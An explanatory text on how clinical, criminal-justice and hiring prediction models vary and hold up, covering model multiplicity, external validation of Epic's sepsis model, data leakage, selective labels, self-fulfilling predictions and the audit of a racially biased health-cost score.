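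The researchers then varied the choices that developers routinely make. They used 33 modelling methods, including different treatments of the measurements and two kinds of model built from decision trees. They prepared the data in 6 ways, measuring tumours by diameter or volume and filling in missing CA125 results by three methods. The training patients came from one of 3 hospitals, in Leuven, Malmö or Rome. These choices gave 33 × 6 × 3 = 594 scenarios. For each scenario, the researchers trained models on 100 random samples of patients, producing 59,400 models, and they repeated the whole exercise for samples of 400, 2,000 and 10,000 patients. Every model estimated the risk for the same 100 real patients from Leuven, none of whom was in the training data.

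Barreñada and colleagues distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is chance in the outcome itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the best model. They divide the epistemic part into three:

- Estimation uncertainty comes from the accident of which patients are in the training sample.
- Model uncertainty comes from the choice of method.
- Applicability uncertainty comes from differences in how hospitals define and measure things, and in which patients they see.

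The table gives the average results for one patient. The spread is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of her estimates. The minority is the share of models that put her on the less common side of the 0.1 threshold for surgery. The rows for the training sample, data preparation and hospital use only logistic regression.

| What varied | Spread, 400 training patients | Spread, 10,000 training patients | Minority, 400 | Minority, 10,000 |
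|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample | 0.22 | 0.04 | 6% | 1% |
| Modelling method | 0.22 | 0.18 | 6% | 5% |
| Data preparation | 0.11 | 0.09 | 5% | 4% |
| Hospital | 0.15 | 0.11 | 8% | 8% |
| Everything | 0.46 | 0.39 | 12% | 11% |

More data nearly eliminated estimation uncertainty but barely reduced the other kinds. Even with 10,000 training patients, one patient's estimates covered almost the whole scale from 0 to 1, and for some patients the models were evenly split on whether to operate. The average AUROC, the usual measure of performance, did not reveal this disagreement because it stayed between 0.91 and 0.94 in every row of the table. A conventional confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in the first row. A doctor could therefore see a narrow interval around an estimate when another competent team would have produced a very different one.

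The hospital matters partly because 37% of the tumours in the Leuven training data were malignant, compared with 23% in Malmö and 50% in Rome. The actual risk for patients with the same six measurements may differ between the cities.

The figure of 0.39 needs some caution because the models were not equally good. With 10,000 training patients, their AUROCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.98. Some scenarios split each measurement into "high" and "low", which statisticians generally advise against. One method of filling in missing CA125 results used the patient's diagnosis, which a doctor would not yet have when she needs the prediction. Better modelling practice would remove some of the disagreement between models.

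For the larger samples, software generated 100,000 artificial patients for each hospital by imitating about 1,000 real ones, so generating more of them does not remove any peculiarities of the real sample. The results were almost the same with 400 real patients, with a spread of 0.46 and a minority of 11%. The high rate of malignancy also widens the spread, which would be smaller for a rare disease.

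Other limits probably make the uncertainty look too small. The researchers used existing records, which restricted how far they could vary definitions and populations, and all the models started from the same six predictors. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the purest form of the reference class problem, in which one developer records a fact that another leaves out. Most of the variations instead produced different risk estimates for people with the same six characteristics.

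### Why the hospital might use the model anyway

Barreñada and colleagues argue that a hospital is justified in using a model if patients do better overall, even though an equally useful model would have advised some of them differently. Doctors should take this uncertainty into account when they discuss treatment with a patient, and the model should inform the decision without dictating it.

A threshold of 0.1 implies that missing one cancer is as bad as referring nine patients for surgery needlessly. With errors weighted this way, the median model trained on 10,000 patients achieved 18% of the possible improvement over referring everyone. That is equivalent to sparing about 9 of the 51 test patients with benign tumours a needless referral without missing any cancers. But the worst models did considerably more harm than referring everyone, so a hospital has to show that its own model is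 beneficial.

The argument is strongest when the people who bear the risk of a mistake also benefit from the model. Each patient has a reason to want the model used before anyone knows which patients it will get wrong. A prisoner has less reason to accept a model that may wrongly delay his release, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

### Equally accurate models with opposite predictions

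*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines predictive multiplicity as the existence of models that perform almost equally well on a problem but give conflicting predictions. The paper measures it in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one competing model would reverse. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer switched to a single competing model.

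In the simplest example, 100 people fall into four types of equal size. Each of four models is wrong about a different type and right about the other three, so all four are 75% accurate. Any two models disagree about 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100% because everyone's prediction depends on the choice of model. When two yes-or-no predictions for the same person conflict, one of them must be wrong, so the share of people two models disagree about can't exceed the sum of their error rates. The possible disagreement is therefore largest where outcomes are hardest to predict.

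Marx and colleagues fitted their own models to ProPublica's data from Broward County. The best was wrong about a third of the time. Replacing it with another model at most one percentage point less accurate could change up to 17% of predictions (the discrepancy), and 44% of predictions changed under at least one such model (the ambiguity). Across eight datasets on new arrests and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. For arrests for violent crime in Broward County, the developer's choice of model could change the prediction for 73% of Black defendants and 37% of white defendants.

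Ambiguity is a worst-case measure because it involves searching separately for a model that reverses each person's prediction. When Marx and colleagues instead compared 1,100 models that an ordinary developer might produce, ambiguity in the main dataset fell from 44% to 10%. But counting only reversed predictions can miss large differences in scores. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an artificial example in which two models make identical yes-or-no predictions for everyone, but one puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other puts it at 40.0%.

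*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), a newer study, found less conflict between models. It examined RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to help assess the risk that a prisoner will commit a new crime and return to prison. Singh and Castillo built 78 simple scoring rules that could replace RisCanvi, all with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. The rules gave quite different weights to the same facts, but two picked at random gave the same result for 91% of people, and all 78 gave the same result for nearly 70%. For two random models in the ovarian cancer experiment, the first figure would be between 80% and 89%.

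Most of the conflicts concerned people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo think the requirements they imposed on the rules, such as that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's score, may have helped limit the conflicts. But the 78 rules are only a sample of the possible ones, so the 30% of people whose prediction depended on the choice of rule is a minimum. The work on Broward County shows how much a more thorough search can add to such a figure.

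### Is an arbitrary decision unfair?

People in that 30% might well complain that their predictions are arbitrary. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrariness alone does not wrong anyone, at least when a private employer or lender makes the decision. An algorithm follows rules, so the complaint can't be that the decision followed none. They think the complaint most plausibly means that the method serves the lender's own aims badly. But a lender does not owe it to applicants to make money efficiently. If it turns down a good borrower because of an irrelevant quirk in its data, both lose out, but the lender has not wronged her. An employer does wrong someone if it ignores criteria it promised to apply or rejects them because of race, but the wrong then lies in the broken promise or the discrimination.

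This argument is harder to apply to prisons and courts. The law limits what judges may consider, and the state owes a prisoner a justification that an employer may not owe a job applicant. A prisoner has a serious objection if an equally good model would have recommended release, even if this happens only once.

Creel and Hellman argue that, for employers and lenders, the moral problem is scale. If every employer uses the same model, one quirk can shut the same person out of a whole line of work. An exclusion that serious needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule isn't one. This may happen even when separate companies train their own models, if they all use the same data. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) reports experiments in which sharing training data reliably made the same people lose out repeatedly, while sharing an underlying model had mixed effects.

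*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for repeated exclusion in 4 million real job applications to 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. The company reuses the results for 330 days, so one poor result can count against someone for most of a year. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% every time, more than chance would predict. In simulations of wider job searches, applicants had to apply for 25 positions before the share rejected everywhere fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

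Some repeated rejection would occur even without a shared supplier, because a weak candidate is likely to do badly everywhere. But when Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every model, every applicant passed at least one, so the models rated nobody unsuitable for every job. Most applicants applied only once, so the data on repeated rejection come from an unusually persistent minority.

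Hedden and Raghavan (2026) persuasively reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that, if the number of jobs is fixed, using different models would change which people go without one, but not how many. When employers share a ranking, the first hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up, so rejection by one does not mean rejection by all.

This reply does not work as well for loans, because a lender can lend to everyone who scores below its threshold. Suppose that three lenders each refuse 10% of good borrowers and 70% of future defaulters, as in the earlier trial. If they share a model, 10% of good borrowers can't get a loan from any of them, compared with 0.1% if their models make independent errors. But independent errors would also reduce the share of future defaulters whom all three refuse from 70% to 34%, which would cost the lenders money. Real models tend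 to make many of the same errors, which would shrink both effects.

### Averaging, abstaining and drawing lots

The simplest remedy is to average the scores of many models. This works well against estimation uncertainty, because chance differences between samples tend to cancel out. Hedden and Raghavan also favour averaging in principle for hiring, since a combined model can use more information than any of its parts, although they doubt that it is always feasible. But averaging makes a score harder to explain, and if every employer uses the same average, they can still all exclude the same people. Averaging also doesn't show which reference class is right. For example, averaging the models from Leuven, Malmö and Rome would give a patient a risk that may not be correct in any of the three cities.

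A model could instead abstain, leaving the decision to a person. Barreñada and colleagues suggest starting with patients who have the equivalent of fewer than ten similar cases in the training data. That would catch only estimation uncertainty, which was the smallest source of disagreement once the training sample was large. To catch more, a developer would have to build competing models and refer everyone who received conflicting predictions to a person. In Catalonia, that would be about 30% of prisoners, and the outcome would then depend on which member of staff reviewed the case.

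Creel and Hellman prefer a lottery among equally good models. In their example, 10 of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One model identifies all of them except Juan, and another identifies all except Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If each employer picks one of the two models at random, the chance that ten employers all reject him is about 1 in 1,000, and they lose no accuracy. Hedden and Raghavan object that fairness may require giving jobs to the strongest candidates, with nothing left to chance. This objection is weak when the models are equally good and the employer has no other evidence about who is stronger. But a lottery does little for a prisoner with a single parole hearing, because he has no later draws to make up for a bad one.

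Singh and Castillo propose a different rule for punishment, based on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Each prisoner receives the lowest score that any of the 78 rules gives him. Compared with the scoring rules they started from, this approach would have wrongly flagged about 200 fewer of the 1,881 people and missed about 77 more who returned to prison. When reoffenders and non-reoffenders were weighted equally, it was slightly more accurate than averaging or choosing a rule at random. A single rule with a higher threshold would also have flagged fewer people, so the advantage may not come from using many rules. Since each rule added to the pool can lower prisoners' scores but never raise them, someone still has to decide which rules are good enough to include.

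## Validation studies: how predictions hold up on new people and in new places

Anyone deciding whether a prediction rule is good enough needs to know how well it predicts for people whose data were not used to build it. A good fit to the training records is weak evidence of this, because a flexible model can match them perfectly by memorising them. Validation means testing the rule on other people. Some kinds of validation are much more demanding than others, and each relies on an assumption that a harder test might show to be false.

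### From held-out records to a trial

The easiest test uses held-out data. The lender trains the model on a random four-fifths of its past borrowers, then compares scores with outcomes for the rest. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists conditions that make the error on such a sample a good estimate of the error on new cases. The model must be independent of the test data, the test cases must be independent draws from the population of interest, and there must be enough of them. The number needed depends on what is being measured. With 1,000 test cases, the lender's accuracy of 88% is uncertain by about two percentage points either way. Its true positive rate of 70% is uncertain by about nine, because only 100 of those cases are defaulters.

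A random split makes the test borrowers resemble the training borrowers, but next year's applicants may differ, so a stricter test uses records from a later period. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* (2025) built models from children's records from January 2016 to February 2020 and tested them on records from 2021 and 2022. Such a test can show whether a model has become less accurate over time, but not how it would perform in hospitals that didn't supply the data.

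External validation tests a model on data from another site. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) trained a network to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using tissue images from one Dutch hospital. Its AUROC was 0.98 on other slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on slides from a second hospital, which stained its tissue differently. The network therefore ranked a cancer-free image above a cancerous one three times as often at the second hospital, in 6% of pairs rather than 2%.

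Pizzochero and Ratti also question whether correct answers like these are predictions at all. Philosophers distinguish predicting a fact from accommodating it, which means building a theory to fit it. Training selects a network because it fits certain patterns, so in their view a correct answer on a new slide with the same patterns is largely an accommodation. A hospital can use the network either way, but their argument explains why a high score on familiar kinds of slides is little evidence of how it will do on unfamiliar ones.

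All these tests use old records. In a silent test, the model scores current patients but staff do not see the scores, which shows whether it works with the information available at the time. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which patients' care involves the model, then compare outcomes between the two groups. Only the trial directly tests whether using the model helps patients, and few models reach one. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* covers 235 models from 84 studies, and researchers had rigorously tested only a limited number of them on outside data.

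### How leakage inflates results

A test can also go wrong through leakage, which means that the model has information it would not have in real use. Suppose the lender's records include the number of reminder letters sent to each borrower. The lender sends these letters after missed payments, so a model that uses this number will predict default almost perfectly in the held-out records. It will be useless for new applicants, who have not received any letters. The ovarian cancer experiment included a milder case, where one method of filling in missing blood results used the patient's diagnosis.

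Leakage is hard to spot when the same people appear in both the training and test data. If a fifth of the test applicants were also in the training data and the model has memorised their outcomes, a model that is 88% accurate on new applicants will appear to be 90.4% accurate. Developers can cause a similar problem by using the whole dataset to choose the predictors before splitting it. A language model that "forecasts" past events may have been trained on text that describes them.

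In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan gathered reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, in which complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression. After they corrected the errors, the complex models were not meaningfully better.

Reusing the same test data can also inflate results, because developers keep whatever happens to score well. For years, researchers compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how another team tested the classifiers on new photographs collected by the same method. The classifiers did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The drop was smaller for the newer, more accurate models, even though their developers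 had had the most time to adapt to the old test. The team therefore attributed the drop to subtle differences in how it had collected the photographs, rather than to reuse of the old test. If so, even a careful attempt to reproduce a test population can miss differences that affect a model's accuracy.

### The sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases

Epic Systems, which supplies record software to many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites.

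*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 University of Michigan study, covered 38,455 hospitalisations. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model's AUROC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%. Sepsis occurred in 843 of those, so about 88% of the flags were wrong. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of the total.

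The count of 843 correct flags overstates the model's benefit, because doctors had already given most of these patients antibiotics on time. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from differences in how sepsis and its onset were defined. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model also used antibiotics as a predictor. It could therefore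 do well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis, which comes close to leakage. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis and its timing.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) provides the best evidence that definitions matter so much. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues silently tested Epic's newer model on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, and graded the same scores against three standard definitions of sepsis.

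| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A vendor could honestly advertise 0.94 while a critic honestly reported 0.85.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on when its predictions were made. Dutta and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the old model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began. The newer model did much better. Its AUROC hardly changed when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but fell to 0.75 under Sepsis-3 when they counted only those from before the first lactate test, which is often an early sign that a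 doctor is worried.

### Where Epic's models stand now

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 34 sites and over 2.3 million patients.

| What the tool predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Average AUROC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
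| Sepsis (older version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's own figure for its deterioration model held up well, so vendors' results are not always inflated. But the averages are a poor guide to how well a tool will work at a particular hospital. For every tool in the table, at least 93% of the variation between results reflected differences between studies and sites rather than chance. In a single study, the sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and sicker patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

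Epic told TechTarget for its article *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the studies mostly concerned its first-generation models. This is a fair reply for sepsis, since all three sepsis studies in the review tested the older version. But more than 100 organisations were still using that version in August 2025.

The newer version is clearly better. Wong and colleagues compared both versions on 227,091 visits in four American health systems, and the new one had a higher AUROC at every site. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Each health system had first adjusted the new model to its local records, so the results do not show how it would perform straight from the vendor.

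False alarms remain common. When Wong and colleagues set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different mix of missed cases and false alarms. The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis within their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic considers such early scores unreliable. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases. If we count them as missed, the model caught only 42% to 54% of cases.

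Duke University's health system developed a rival model, Sepsis Watch, which seems to perform well outside Duke. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 emergency department visits at Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites. Duke researchers took part in the study, so it was not fully independent, but it shows that a model's performance does not always drop sharply at a new site.

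AUROC depends on which patients are in the test, so the reported AUROCs do not show that Duke's model is better than Epic's new one. At Mass General Brigham, Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.89 over all visits under the Sepsis-3 definition, but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, and it is easy to rank a patient with sepsis above one with a minor problem such as a sprained ankle. A fair comparison would run both models on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis.

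### How far a test score reaches

Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a test score directly supports only a claim about performance on data like the test data. Anyone who wants to conclude more needs further evidence. Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 may have been correct for its three sites and its own labels. A hospital in Michigan that relied on it was also assuming that the result would extend to other patients, and that billing codes and treatment times were a good enough measure of sepsis. Both assumptions were doubtful, and a larger sample from the original three sites would not have helped. (The choice of what to measure can also build in unfairness, as a well-known health-cost score did.)

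Rankings of models may hold up better in new settings than their scores do. For ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the evidence supports claims about which classifier is better, but not about how often a classifier will be right elsewhere. The sepsis results fit this pattern so far, since the new model beat the old one at all four sites while its AUROC varied widely. A hospital choosing between the two can therefore learn a lot from other hospitals' results, but it has to measure its own error rates.

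Low scores also need interpretation. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds would turn out, using survey data on more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best models reached 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a layoff. Some researchers took this as a sign that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that this would follow only if the sample was large enough, the models were varied enough and the survey had recorded the features that matter. Even so, the results are good reason to doubt a vendor who promises far better predictions from similar data.

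Freiesleben and Zezulka add that acting on a score is justified only if the decision rule reflects the value of the outcomes, treats subgroups fairly and has no harmful effects on the wider system. A test set can provide little evidence about these effects, partly because earlier decisions determined which outcomes it contains.

### Outcomes known only for some people

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 past applicants had identical records, and a loan officer met them all and lent to the 60 who made a good impression. Six of the 60 defaulted, but 16 of the other 40 would have defaulted too, so the true default rate for people with this record is 22%. A model trained on the 60 borrowers' outcomes will estimate 10%, and a test on held-out borrowers will show the same rate. If the lender then replaces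 the officer with the model and lends to everyone with this record, it will get more than twice as many defaults as it expected.

The sepsis studies have a similar gap, because Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, counts only patients for whom doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the model flags a patient whose sepsis doctors never suspect, the study counts the flag as a false alarm, even though the model is meant to find such patients.

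In criminal justice, researchers often have to choose between faulty labels. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* used convictions instead of arrests so that a wrongful arrest would not count as a new crime. The researchers accepted that undetected crimes would be recorded as no crime.

Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial solution in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail decisions in New York City. Judges there decide whether to release defendants before trial, and only those they release can fail to appear in court. The study took advantage of the fact that judges differ in strictness but receive similar mixes of cases. Suppose that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. (These numbers are invented.) The comparison works as follows:

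1. Take the 90 defendants whom the lenient judges released, all of whose outcomes are known.
2. Have the model choose the 10 with the highest risk and treat them as detained.
3. Compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released.

If fewer of the 80 people the model would release failed to appear in court than of those the strict judges released, the model chose whom to detain better than those judges did. This comparison did not require guessing what a detained person would have done.

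Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce failures to appear in court by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or reduce detention by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear. These figures are less certain than the three-step comparison because they also depend on estimates of how detained defendants would have behaved. The comparison cannot show whether it would be safe to release someone whom even the lenient judges detained, and it does not show how judges would respond to the algorithm's advice.

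### Predictions that make themselves come true

Even complete records can be misleading once people start acting on a model. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best chances, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

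To see what happens to the AUROC, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and that radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

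Twenty more patients die, and the model looks better than before, because the patients it expected to do badly now do even worse.

A calibration check would detect the change, since only 20% of patients with a score of 0.4 now survive. But the usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model. The new model would give these patients a score of 0.2, which would be perfectly calibrated, and they would still go untreated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it is useless for decisions. If it had changed treatment in a way that affected outcomes, the outcomes would no longer match the scores.

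The reverse can happen too. If doctors give an effective drug to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of them will have one, and a model that is saving lives will seem to be getting worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUROC means in each case:

| Whom the model selects for treatment | Treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
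| People at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| People at high risk of a bad outcome | Everybody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| People with a good chance of a good outcome | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| People with a good chance of a good outcome | Everybody | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table assumes that the model divides patients into just two groups and that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, which is rarely true. It still shows that a hospital cannot tell from accuracy alone whether its model is helping.

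The problem is worst when the decision is irreversible. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients whose doctors withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome. The patient then dies as predicted, even if she could have recovered, so the doctors cannot learn from a mistake.

Sepsis alerts could also make their own predictions look correct, though less drastically. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They think the effect was limited, because sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals introduced the new model, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. The silent test at Mass General Brigham avoided the problem because no doctor saw the scores.

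But a silent test cannot show whether the alerts help patients, and a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether they will. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes a model that predicted less well than its vendor had reported. After two emergency departments introduced it, children with sepsis still received fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average. Deaths fell from 6% to 4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Before-and-after comparisons like this one are easy to misread. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model. They warn that staff looking harder for sepsis may diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if care does not improve.

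A randomised trial largely avoids these problems because both groups receive care at the same time and researchers can look for the outcome in the same way in each. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, describe a trial that randomly assigned 80,033 women to have their mammograms read either by two people or by one person with an AI system. Early results showed similar rates of cancer detection and much less work for staff. The comparison with drugs has limits because a hospital may retrain its model a month after the trial, while a pill's formula stays the same.

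## Audits of systems in use: a health-cost score and Amsterdam's welfare check

An audit examines how a system treats the people it is used on, but some organisations never carry one out. Rotterdam told journalists it had never run code to test whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. CNAF, a French social security agency, confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* includes both admissions and explains how a group of investigative journalists audited a third system.

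### What an auditor needs

Ideally, an outside auditor would have the scores, the outcomes, each person's group, and access to the model. Suppose she wants to know how a welfare office's model treats women. If she has scores and sexes but no outcomes, she can compare how often the office flags women and men, but she can't tell which flags were correct. If she has scores and outcomes but doesn't know each person's sex, she can calculate only overall error rates, which may hide a higher error rate for women.

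The office learns the outcomes only of the people it investigates, a common problem called selective labels. The auditor can then calculate the false discovery rate but not the false positive rate, because she doesn't know how many of the unflagged women had made no mistake.

Without access to the model, an auditor can measure a disparity but will struggle to trace its cause or test a remedy. ProPublica audited COMPAS without such access. For an earlier audit of a welfare system, Lighthouse Reports sought the training data, the model file and the code. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, want public bodies to require such access in their contracts with suppliers, along with logs of changes and reports of incidents. A zero-knowledge proof could replace some of this access, but only for tests the auditor already knows to request.

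She also needs data on an outcome other than the one the model predicts, to check whether the developers chose the right thing to predict.

### A score that ranked patients by cost

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. Industry estimates suggest that such software scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one of the largest products, using records from a large academic hospital.

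The researchers had the software's inputs, scores and target variable, along with a detailed record of patients' later health. Outside auditors rarely get this information. The data covered 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients between 2013 and 2015. The software used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

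The main test compared the health of Black and white patients with equal scores, who would have been about equally ill if the score measured need equally well for both races. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than white patients with the same score.

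Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how this affected places in the programme. They compared a white patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

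The 46.5% is the share of places that would go to Black patients, not the share of Black patients who would get help. No real model produced it, and the swaps relied on illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a model can only predict. The swaps also never replaced a white patient with a sicker white patient. The figure shows how large the gap was at the cut-off, but it greatly overstates what the researchers achieved when they retrained the model.

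### The right prediction of the wrong thing

The software was built to predict each patient's total medical costs for the year, and it did so well. Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked calibration by race, with cost as the outcome, would have found little wrong.

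The problem was the difference between cost and need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients. Everyone in the data had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to getting care, such as transport, work, childcare, mistrust of doctors, and doctors' prejudices. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. If a group gets less care for the same illness, a model that accurately predicts spending will rank that group's members below equally ill patients from other groups.

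This problem is called a lack of construct validity, which means that a measurement doesn't capture what its users intend it to represent. A bathroom scale, for example, can be accurate to the gram and still be a poor measure of fitness. The usual validation studies can't detect this fault because they compare predictions with the same target on new patients. Testing the software at more hospitals would only have shown how well it predicted costs there.

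Whether cost was the wrong target depends on what the programme is for. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable, since the programme is partly meant to save money. If that were its only purpose, the evidence would be sound and the objection would be to the policy. But research suggests that these programmes don't reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent medical emergencies, and they increase spending on things like primary care. Total cost was therefore a doubtful target even for a health system whose only goal was to save money.

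Illness is also an imperfect target, because the programme should go to the patients it would help most, and some very sick patients may be beyond its help. Finding out who benefits requires comparing similar patients with and without the extra care. Health systems instead assume that the neediest patients benefit most, and the audit relies on the same assumption. Recorded diagnoses also depend on access to doctors. If Black patients are less likely to get a diagnosis for the same illness, the true gap in health was larger than the audit found.

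### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. They tested each model on patients they had set aside and looked at the 3% with the highest scores.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
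| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, but the differences in performance were modest, so a developer comparing the three on accuracy might have considered the choice unimportant. Yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubled between models.

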